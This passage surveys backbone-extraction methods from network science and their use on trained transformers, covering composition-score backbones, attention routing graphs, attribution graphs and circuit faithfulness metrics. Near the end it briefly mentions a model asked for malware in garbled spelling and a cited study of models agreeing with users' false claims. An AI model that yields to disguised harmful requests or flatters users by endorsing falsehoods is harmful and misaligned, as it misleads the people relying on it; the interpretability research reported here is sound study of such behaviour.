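Suppose the network in the earlier example has ten million passengers. The hub has a tenth of them, so the expected number flying there from the small airport is 100 of its 1,000 passengers. The actual number, 400, is four times that. Now suppose 50 passengers fly from the small airport to another of the same size. The expected number is 0.1, so the actual number is 500 times as high. If each of these two airports has ten routes, the disparity filter drops the route between them, because a share of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.63. The noise-corrected method ranks that route far above the one to the hub.

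The method also estimates how much each ratio could vary by chance, treating the weight as a count of independent events. It keeps an edge if the ratio, after rescaling, exceeds its expected value by a chosen number of standard deviations (1.64 corresponds roughly to the 0.05 level). Coscia and Neffke checked these estimates against how much the weights varied over time. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.87 for four of their six networks, but the estimates were of little use for migration (0.06) and trade (−0.16).

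### Shortest paths

One can also select edges by their role in connecting the network. Grady, Thiemann and Brockmann (2011), in *Robust classification of salient links in complex networks*, define an edge's length as one divided by its weight, so stronger edges are shorter. The shortest paths from each node to all the others form a tree, and an edge's salience is the fraction of these trees that contain it.

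In the real networks studied, almost every edge had a salience close to 0 or close to 1, so the exact cutoff made little difference. The edges near 1 form the high-salience skeleton, which contained 6.8% of the edges in a worldwide air traffic network, 6.5% in the Florida Bay food web and 2.4% in world trade. Some of these edges have low weight, because an edge with low weight still has high salience if it is a node's best connection to the rest of the network.

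*The distance backbone of complex networks* (Simas, Correia and Rocha, 2021) defines a backbone that keeps an edge unless some indirect path between its two nodes is shorter. If the edge from A to B has length 9, and the edges from A to C and from C to B each have length 1, the path through C has length 2, so the rule deletes the direct edge. The backbone is guaranteed to contain every shortest path in the original network and to stay connected if the original was. In a reconstruction of the 2006 airport network, it kept 16% of the edges.

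The deleted edges are redundant only while the shorter paths exist. If node C is removed, the direct edge from A to B may become the best route, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small take over when the usual heads are removed. Simas and colleagues suggest that this redundancy makes real networks robust to failures and attacks.

### Letting the data choose the size

Most of these methods leave the size of the backbone to whoever sets the cutoff. Kirkley (2024), in *Fast nonparametric inference of network backbones for weighted graph sparsification*, instead chooses the backbone that allows the shortest description of the network's weights. The description lists which edges are in the backbone, gives the total weight inside and outside it, and then specifies how each total divides among its edges. Suppose the network has $E$ edges with total weight $W$, and the backbone has $E_b$ edges with total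 weight $W_b$. If the weights are whole numbers of at least 1, the part of the description that depends on the choice of backbone takes

$$\log_2\binom{E}{E_b} + \log_2\binom{W_b-1}{E_b-1} + \log_2\binom{W-W_b-1}{E-E_b-1}$$

bits.

In a network with two edges of weight 50 and eight of weight 1, describing the weights without a backbone takes 41.7 bits. If the two heavy edges form the backbone, specifying which edges they are takes 5.5 bits, and specifying how their total weight of 100 is split between them takes 6.6. The other eight edges need no bits, because eight positive whole numbers that add up to 8 must all be 1. The total is 12.1 bits. Adding a third edge to the backbone would raise it to 19.2 bits, so the method stops at two.

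When applied to a whole network, this method always selects the heaviest edges, so it is a global threshold with an automatic cutoff and can still miss small nodes. Kirkley's local version applies the same calculation to each node's edges separately. In 92 tests on real networks, the global version returned an empty backbone 25 times and the local version twice. When both found a backbone, neither kept more than about 35% of the edges.

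### How the methods compare

Yassin and colleagues ran several methods on their network of 382 airports:

| Method | Routes kept | Passengers kept | Airports kept | Pairs of airports still connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum spanning tree | 3% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Busiest route of each airport | 3% | 17% | 100% | 38% |
| High-salience skeleton | 3% | 9% | 91% | 10% |
| Distance backbone | 6% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

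The first three backbones are about the same size but differ greatly in how much of the network they keep connected. The distance backbone keeps the most connected, although a user interested in clusters of airports might prefer a different backbone.

They also compared the distributions of network properties before and after filtering, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap). For edge weights, the gap was 0.80 for a global threshold, 0.70 for the disparity filter and 0.32 for the best of the statistical filters. For the number of edges per node, the global threshold had the smallest gap of any method, at 0.40, compared with 0.49 for the disparity filter. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on the property compared.

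Coscia and Neffke instead predicted the weights in their country networks from factors such as distance and population, and checked whether the predictions fitted better on the backbone than on the full network. Only the noise-corrected backbone improved the fit in all six networks, by 10% to 124%. The disparity filter improved it in two and made it worse in four. Backbones whose edges follow simple patterns score better on this test, so a method would score worse for keeping edges that are real but unusual.

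Kirkley compared six backbone extraction methods on real networks and found low overlap between the backbones from nearly all pairs of methods. The exception was the local description-length method and a disparity filter set to keep the same number of edges, whose backbones shared about two-thirds of their edges on average.

### What a backbone explains

Network scientists usually judge a backbone by how much of the network's weight and how many of its nodes it retains, and by how well it preserves the network's overall shape. These measures all describe the original network, with every edge in place. The airport backbone accounts for 83% of passengers, but they chose their flights when all 11,890 routes were open. The figure doesn't predict how many people would fly if airlines ran only the backbone, which would leave a third of the airports without flights.

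Unlike passenger numbers, contributions to a margin can also cancel each other out, so a set of paths with 83% of the total strength could still favor the wrong answer.

Testing whether a system works on its backbone alone requires running it without the rest, which for a neural network means ablating everything outside the backbone. Kirkley did a version of this with an epidemic model on a network of contacts between students, estimating how easily a disease must pass from person to person before it can spread through the whole group. Both description-length backbones gave almost exactly the same estimate as the full network, in about a tenth of the computing time. The disparity filter at the 0.05 level was less accurate.

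The high-salience skeleton failed completely. The estimate based on it was that the disease could spread widely only if every contact passed it on. But in simulations by Grady and colleagues on different networks, salience had predicted well which edges an epidemic would use when all edges were available.

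## Backbones drawn from trained transformers

Edges in an airport network are weighted by passenger numbers, but a transformer's edges can be weighted in several ways, each of which produces a different graph. Researchers have drawn these graphs from a model's learned weights, from the activity of its attention heads on ordinary text, and from its computation on a single prompt. They then choose which edges to keep, and not all of them have used ablation to check that the choice matters.

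Earlier network-theory studies of neural networks mostly computed summary statistics for small models and did not extract backbones. For example, *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) measured quantities such as the total weight entering each neuron in simple image networks.

### A map of the weights

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the composition score to rate all 633 million pairs of components in GPT-2 small that could exchange a signal. Most of the pairs consist of two neurons, but the backbone covers only attention heads. The model's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The later head in each pair has three inputs, so there are 28,512 candidate edges.

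To find the unusually strong edges, Wang first used a null model based on random rotation. It leaves the strengths of both heads' directions unchanged but turns one head's set of directions at random within the stream. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions of the two heads, and in a space of $d$ dimensions the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$. The expected squared score is therefore $1/768$ for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. Wang also derived the variance, which gives each edge a standardized score:

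$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}}$$

where $C$ is the composition score. About 47% of the candidate edges scored at least two standard deviations above chance. Another 42% scored at least two below, which means that the two heads use directions that overlap less than random ones would. In a model with random weights, only about 2% fell on each side.

So many edges pass the test because the null model assumes that the heads' directions are unrelated. That is true of an untrained network, but training affects all heads together. For example, heads in every layer read the directions that hold the token embeddings. Two heads that both use widely used directions will overlap more than chance even if neither depends on the other, so passing the test mostly shows that a pair belongs to a trained network. Miccichè and Mantegna made a similar objection to the disparity filter.

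Wang therefore selected edges with a second null, fitted to the trained model itself. Wang compared each edge with others that enter the same kind of input and span the same number of layers. For each of these 33 groups, Wang took the median score and estimated the spread from the typical distance to the median. A standard correction for multiple tests then limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This left 1,051 edges, or 3.7% of the candidates, with cutoffs around three standard deviations above the median. Using an ordinary mean and standard deviation instead removes 61% of the selected edges, because the strong edges inflate the estimated spread.

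The fitted null measures an edge's strength relative to the other edges in its group. It assumes that most edges in a group are unexceptional, so if training had strengthened half of them, the median would rise and many of the strengthened edges would look ordinary. More than 12,000 edges exceeded the rotation null but were still placed in the remainder, and the procedure does not show that they are unimportant.

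Heads seven or more layers apart were about twice as likely to be linked as heads in adjacent layers (11–14% of pairs versus 6%). Many of the selected edges therefore skip most of the network, which would allow short paths.

### Ablating a community of heads

The selected edges connect 133 of the 144 heads. Wang divided these heads into five communities using the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more internal links than their members' total number of links would predict. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy repeated text. Wang ablated this community because its likely function was already known.

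The test prompts were 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can predict only the second block, by copying the first. GPT-2 small's prediction error fell by 12.4 nats per token between the two blocks (a fall of one nat means the right token becomes about 2.7 times as probable). Wang used this fall to measure copying, then ablated heads by fixing each one's output at its average value and measured how much of the fall disappeared.

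Ablating the whole community reduced copying by 94.7%, while ablating random sets of 30 heads from the same layers reduced it by a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community includes other heads that matter as a group but that a search for induction heads would miss.

This is good evidence that the weights contain information about function, but it shows only that the community is necessary for copying. Showing that it is sufficient would require ablating the other 114 heads and checking whether copying continued. The experiment also removed whole heads rather than individual edges. Fixing a head's output disables all its connections, including those outside the backbone, so the result does not show that the 1,051 selected edges carry the signal.

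Wang repeated the test on five other models. The random sets in this table contain as many heads as the community but none of its members.

| Model | Heads in community | Community | Five induction heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 3.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
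| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 41.3% | 2.9% |

Figures above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, ablating the five induction heads barely affected copying, so a circuit made of only the most obvious heads would poorly represent what the model needs. We can conclude little from the GPT-Neo result, because ablating random heads did almost as much damage as ablating the known ones. In Pythia 2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, so it is not a small backbone.

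Wang also looked for directions in the residual stream that many heads share. Deleting two such directions removed 82–96% of the copying in six models. It also damaged much more than copying, raising the error on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models.

### Correlated activity

Some connections that look strong in the weights may never carry a signal on real text. *Circuit Tracing* describes this problem for learned features: some pairs have large weights between them but are never active together. When one feature's connections were ranked by weight alone, many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to it.

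In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used methods from neuroscience, which distinguishes the physical fibers between brain regions from correlations in the regions' activity. As a counterpart to the fibers, they used the size of the product of two heads' weight matrices. For activity, they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of varied text, recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token, and calculated the correlation between every pair of heads. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so their outputs can rise and fall together because the stream does. In the main version of their analysis, they therefore removed the part of each head's activity that they could predict from the size of the stream.

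They then compared communities of correlated heads with the published circuit for the indirect object task, whose heads have seven different roles. The communities partly reflect the circuit. On average, 81–85% of the circuit's heads were in the community that held most of the heads with their role, compared with 70% for a model with random weights and about 66% for shuffled role labels. Normalized mutual information, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1, is also higher when different roles are in different communities. It was 0.37–0.41, compared with 0.05 for random weights and about 0.17 for shuffled labels.

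The same method worked on Llama 3.1 8B, in which groups of four heads share their key and value weights. Correlations were 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in different groups of the same layer.

However, two heads can be correlated without being connected on a path. Heads with the same role in the indirect object circuit do similar work in parallel, so they are active on the same tokens whether or not one feeds the other. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, yet correlations within layers were strong in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M.

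The weights were also a poor guide to activity. Across all pairs of heads that could be connected, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia 160M and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. It was higher in some parts of the models, such as the early layers of Pythia 160M (0.40). A backbone of the strongest weights would therefore probably share few edges with one of the strongest correlations. Li and colleagues did not use ablation, so their results do not show which backbone would better explain behavior.

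### Attention on a single prompt

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, drew a graph for each prompt from a single run of the model. The nodes are positions in the text. Each edge represents one attention head moving information from one position to another. An edge's score is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source. The method starts at the last position and keeps the 15 highest-scoring edges leading into it. It then does the same for the positions those edges came from, for four rounds in total.

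On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the method kept an average of 195 edges. Setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one reduced the margin between the two names by 5.30, compared with an average of 0.13 for ten random sets of the same size. For copying a repeated pattern, the method kept 71 edges, and ablating them lowered the right token's logit by 4.42, compared with 0.09 for random edges. Ablating the kept edges had a larger effect than ablating random ones on all 100 prompts for both tasks in GPT-2 small, but not on 19 of 100 copying prompts in GPT-2 medium.

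The comparison is not entirely fair. Manvi and Tajreen point out that ablating random edges removes far less total attention, because most attention weights are small. If a kept edge has an attention weight of 0.5 and a random one has 0.01, ablating the first removes 50 times as much attention, and the model might perform worse just from losing that much input. They say that matching the random sets for total attention would reduce the gap, but they did not measure by how much.

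The edge score also does not depend on which word the model predicts, so it would select the same edges to explain the logit of "Mary" as to explain that of "the". The method needs one run of the model, whereas patching every head in GPT-2 small takes 145. It usually found several known induction-related heads, but it found the later heads of the known circuits only some of the time, so a large effect under ablation did not mean that it had recovered the whole circuit.

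### Attribution graphs

Each attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing*, by researchers at Anthropic, starts from a particular output and describes a single prompt. The graph's main nodes are learned features, which belong to a substitute for the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. On its own, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

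To match the original model exactly on a given prompt, the method corrects the substitute's errors by adding fixed values. These corrections become error nodes, which send signals to later nodes but receive none, and nobody knows what they represent. The method also fixes the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. Every direct effect between features is then linear, and the weight of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by a fixed number. The sum of the signals entering a feature determines whether it becomes active and how strongly.

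Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the weights entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Write the result as a matrix $A$ with one row for each receiving node and one column for each sending node.
3. Calculate

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

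Since a path's strength is the product of its edge weights, $A^2$ gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths, and $B$ covers paths of every length without listing them individually. The series ends because signals only move forward through the network.

Suppose the output draws 0.6 of its input from feature A, 0.3 from feature B and 0.1 from an error node. A draws 0.9 from the input token and 0.1 from error, while B draws 0.5 from each. Two paths lead from the token to the output without touching an error node:

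| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → A → output | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Token → B → output | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Total free of error | 0.69 |

Error nodes contribute the remaining 0.31: 0.10 enters at the output, 0.06 through A and 0.15 through B. The strongest path carries 0.54, or 78% of the total excluding error nodes.

### Pruning and graph scores

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define the two scores that researchers use to judge these graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output entirely through features, which is 0.69 in the example. The completeness score gives partial credit. It measures what share of each node's input comes from something other than error, then averages over the nodes in proportion to their influence, with a weight of 1 for the output.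 In the example that gives

$$\frac{1(0.9) + 0.6(0.9) + 0.3(0.5)}{1 + 0.6 + 0.3} = 0.84$$

(In research on circuits, completeness usually refers to an ablation test, which is a different thing.)

In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A simpler substitute, whose features each write to a single layer, scores 0.78 and 0.37. Its paths are also longer, averaging 3.7 steps rather than 2.3, and error can enter at every step. If each step retains about 80% of the signal, 2.3 steps retain about 60% and 3.7 steps about 44%.

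To prune a graph, the researchers rank its nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

In the example, the influences are 0.69 for the token, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.31 for the error nodes together, for a total of 1.9. The token and A account for 68% of this total. Adding B would raise the share to 84%, so an 80% threshold excludes B and keeps only the strongest path. Discarded nodes count as error, so the replacement score falls from 0.69 to 0.54 and completeness from 0.84 to 0.71. The influences add up to more than 1 because a signal passing from the token through A counts toward both, so keeping 80% of the influence is not the same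 as keeping 80% of the signal, let alone 80% of the behavior.

*Circuit Tracing* gives results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The size of a graph at a given threshold varies a lot between models and prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a threshold of 0.7 kept about 585 features in Gemma 2 2B, and a threshold of 0.4 kept 40 to 80. Even these small graphs usually contained an essential intermediate step. For 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Patel and colleagues found features for the intermediate place (here, Texas) in 99 of the graphs.

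### Do the scores predict what the model does?

Both graph scores come from the graph alone, without ablation. They measure how much of the explanation runs through features, which may differ from how much of the behavior those features produce.

*Circuit Tracing* tested influence by ablating the features in 20 graphs one at a time. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablation better than direct edge weights did, which supports adding up longer paths. But one layer after a change, the substitute's response had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's, and the differences grew as the effects spread through later layers.

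A feature with high influence also doesn't necessarily determine the particular answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to change which state capital Gemma 2 2B named by suppressing features for one state and amplifying those for another. When they chose features that responded to the relevant city, state or capital, the model switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. When they instead chose the most influential features, with about the same total influence, it switched for 4.2%, compared with 0.7% for random features. This is probably because many influential features are needed for every such question, like those that detect that it asks for a capital, so swapping them changes little.

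Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so they omit the computations that produce those weights. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". An induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the head attended to it. Wang's community of heads supports this same copying behavior, so the choice of graph determines whether the important part of the mechanism is visible.

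Graphs also omit inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent a known person suppress others that would lead the model to say it can't answer. A graph would have to include those suppressed features to explain why the model answers.

Error nodes can also hide most of the computation. When someone used garbled spelling to ask the same model for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

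### What does not transfer from network science

Unlike passenger numbers, signals in a neural network are often negative. Suppose the output in the earlier example receives +6 from A, +3 from B and +1 from error, for a total of 10. If B's signal is −3 instead, the total is 4, but the shares based on absolute values are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing B changes the output to 7 in both cases, down from 10 in the first and up from 4 in the second.

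Using the signed weights does not solve this. With B at −3, A's share of the total would be 1.5, but the formula expects shares between 0 and 1. A related problem is that positive and negative weights can cancel in a standard measure of how unevenly a node's weight is distributed. La Malfa and colleagues noted this and replaced the measure. The methods in this section mostly ignore signs when they choose edges. Wang's score has no sign, and Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero before forming communities. Attribution graphs keep the signs of their edges, but the influence scores used for pruning ignore them.

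A second difference is that a neural network's response to losing an edge is not proportional to the edge's weight. Suppose a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds 4, and two edges supply 3 and 2. Removing the weaker edge takes away 40% of the input but turns the feature off completely. If the edges supply 5 and 2 instead, the feature stays on when the weaker edge is removed.

The graph also changes with the prompt. Researchers can combine a year of flights into one network, but a feature that matters in one sentence may be inactive in the next. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Averaging over prompts would make each feature look weak, even if it were essential to some of them.

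These differences would affect any use of the disparity filter. The methods described here use other rules, but the filter would be easy to apply to an attribution graph because step 2 of the influence calculation already produces the shares it uses.

Attribution graphs rank edges for pruning by a global score, which is the edge's share of the input to the node it enters multiplied by that node's influence. An edge into an important feature with many inputs can therefore outrank an edge into a minor feature with few, even if its share is smaller.

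| | Edge into important feature | Edge into minor feature |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of receiving feature | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Number of inputs | 100 | 10 |
| Share of the edge | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Global score | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Disparity p-value | 0.135 | 0.002 |

A global cutoff of 0.007 would keep the first edge and drop the second. The disparity filter at the 0.05 level would do the opposite, preserving the main source of a feature that has little effect on this prompt but might have more on another. The filter would have to run before the nodes are pruned, since pruning would probably remove the minor feature. If the important feature drew 1% of its input from each of its 100 sources, however, none of those edges would have the 3% share required to pass, and the filter would cut the feature off from everything that activates it.

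## Faithfulness: how much the kept part reproduces

To test a circuit directly, researchers ablate the remainder and compare the result with the intact model's behavior. The usual score is faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average margin over a set of prompts. It is $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(C)$ with the remainder ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated. The denominator is the behavior to be explained, and the numerator is the part of it that the circuit restores. The score is 0 when the circuit's average margin equals that of the fully ablated model, and 1 when it equals that of the intact model.

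Suppose the intact margin is 3.5 and the circuit's margin is 1.4. If the corrupted prompts replace the second "John" with a third name, $m(\varnothing)$ is about 0 and faithfulness is 1.4/3.5, or 0.4. If the corrupted prompts swap the two names, $m(\varnothing)$ is −3.5. Even if the circuit's margin stayed at 1.4, faithfulness would be 4.9/7, or 0.7.

Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that score at least 0.85, which is close to the best-known result in the field.

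### The 87% result

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the indirect object task by keeping its 26 attention heads and replacing the other heads' outputs with their means. The average margin fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original margin. They did not subtract a baseline, so the 87% figure matches the formula above only if the fully ablated model has a margin of zero.

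The circuit uses each of its 26 heads only at certain positions in the sentence, so it includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. But the test left every MLP layer intact, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. The 87% therefore measures what the 26 heads achieve together with all the MLP layers.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, scored even better. Its margin was within 0.1 of the intact model's, or about 97% of it. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because removal tests more easily showed that the smaller one was missing components the model uses.

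### Accuracy, divergence and retained weight

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. A circuit that halves every margin has the same accuracy as the model but a faithfulness of only 0.5. A circuit can also have near-perfect faithfulness but fail on many of the prompts that the model gets right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested an eight-head circuit from the small model that completes Python documentation. With mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 1.017 but agreed with the model on only 77% of the prompts that the model got right.

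They also measured agreement on the model's mistakes. On the indirect object task, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 by their version of the formula. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right name on the other 85% of the model's errors. Its higher accuracy on those prompts makes it a worse explanation of the model's behavior.

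The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes in the whole output distribution, is

$$D = \sum_t P_M(t) \ln \frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

where $P_M(t)$ and $P_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. Suppose the two give these probabilities:

| | "Mary" | "John" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Circuit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

"Mary" is 16 times as probable as "John" in both rows, so the margins are equal and faithfulness is 1. The divergence is at least 0.32, because the circuit gives much less probability than the model does to words other than these two names.

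A circuit whose edges are chosen to minimize this divergence may not reproduce errors. Zhang and colleagues tested three such circuits, found by automated methods. With mean ablation, the circuits reproduced between 11% and 42% of the model's errors.

Unlike all of these measures, the share of edge weight retained requires no ablation. In the earlier example of paths that cancel, the two strongest paths hold 96% of the total strength, but their faithfulness is zero when the baseline is zero.

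### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Size of the nodes | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Reference value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, or noise |
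| Positions | Every token, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit or the remainder |

Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of ablation choices. Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit to see how much these choices matter. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and the median was well above 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions. This result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so this test fits their hypothesis best. Ablating nodes is more lenient because it keeps every connection between two kept heads, even those outside the circuit.

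Using values from another prompt instead of means lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the means. They were also higher for prompts that mention the right name second ("When John and Mary went...") than for prompts that mention it first.

Zhang and colleagues later measured the effect of the reference value. They tested the 26-head circuit and the three circuits found automatically, one each by ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time; the integrated gradients method of Hanna and colleagues; and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. The last column uses constants trained to keep the ablated model's output close to the intact model's, an approach that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares with older approaches.

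| Circuit | Mean | Value on another prompt | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 in the first column and the closest in the second. So the reference value affects the ranking of circuits as well as their scores.

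Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's signal with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the edge doesn't need to be in the circuit. Replacing it with zero erases the positions, so the edge has to be included. Three automated methods had seemed to do badly on such models because they used values from other prompts, while the "true" circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

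For the indirect object task, the equivalent question is whether the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. The circuit would need that mechanism under zero ablation, but not when ablated components are replaced with their averages over similar sentences, because those averages already include the mechanism's output.

### What later studies do about it

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the circuit where possible, for example by ablating edges if the circuit is a list of edges. There is often no right choice of reference value, and they ask researchers to state exactly what they did.

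Some researchers have since standardized the test. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark pairs each prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt, so that all circuits are tested on the same task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used this setup to compare eight methods from three teams. The shared setup makes the scores comparable, but a circuit that passes might still fail with a different reference value.

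Some papers repeat their experiments with more than one ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, then repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the choice of method affected one of their conclusions. When they used values from other prompts, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input used to find them than on other kinds. This advantage was not statistically significant with mean ablation, and it disappeared with zero ablation.

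Under zero ablation, circuits were much more accurate in lenient tests than in strict ones. In models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35–90% of their accuracy if all the outgoing edges of the kept components stayed active, but accuracy was at most 0.5% if only the selected edges did.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses values from corrupted prompts for ablation, and also reports how its circuits perform under other kinds of ablation. With mean ablation, a 512-edge circuit for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B, while one of the same size in Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of 0.00. Circuits that held up without corrupted-prompt values generally contained most of the graph. A small circuit's score may therefore depend heavily on the information supplied by the values used for ablation.

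### Scores above 1

Faithfulness exceeds 1 when the remainder suppresses the behavior. Suppose the circuit contributes +5.0 to the margin and the remainder contributes −1.5, so the intact margin is 3.5. Ablating the remainder raises the margin to 5.0, so with a baseline of zero, faithfulness is 5.0 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43.

GPT-2 small has heads that work this way on the indirect object task, attending to a name and lowering its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes late heads that reduce the margin, so ablating them increases it.

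Whether overshoot is good depends on the purpose. A score of 1.5 is better than 1 for someone who wants a small network that performs the task well. But a kept part that scores 1.5 is as inaccurate a description of the original model as one that scores 0.5, because it omits whatever reduced the original's margin by a third.

A high score can also result from a small denominator. One model tested in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) agreed with users' false claims only 1% of the time when intact, and restoring a single head raised this rate by 40 percentage points. Dividing by the 1% baseline would give a very large ratio, so the paper recommends using the change in the rate as the main result.

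### Averages over prompts

A score of 1 can also hide large differences between prompts. Suppose the baseline is zero and a circuit gives these results on four prompts:

| Prompt | Intact margin | Circuit margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.85 |

The average intact and circuit margins are both 3.5, so faithfulness for the whole set is 1, although no single prompt scores near 1. Averaging the four scores gives 1.85, because the prompts with small intact margins have the largest scores. A fifth prompt with an intact margin of 0.01 and a circuit margin of 1 would score 100, which would raise the average score to 21.5 but the ratio of the average margins to only 1.07.

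Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, as does *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). When Miller and colleagues instead averaged each prompt's ratio for the indirect object circuit, the result was substantially higher than 87%. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst case as well.

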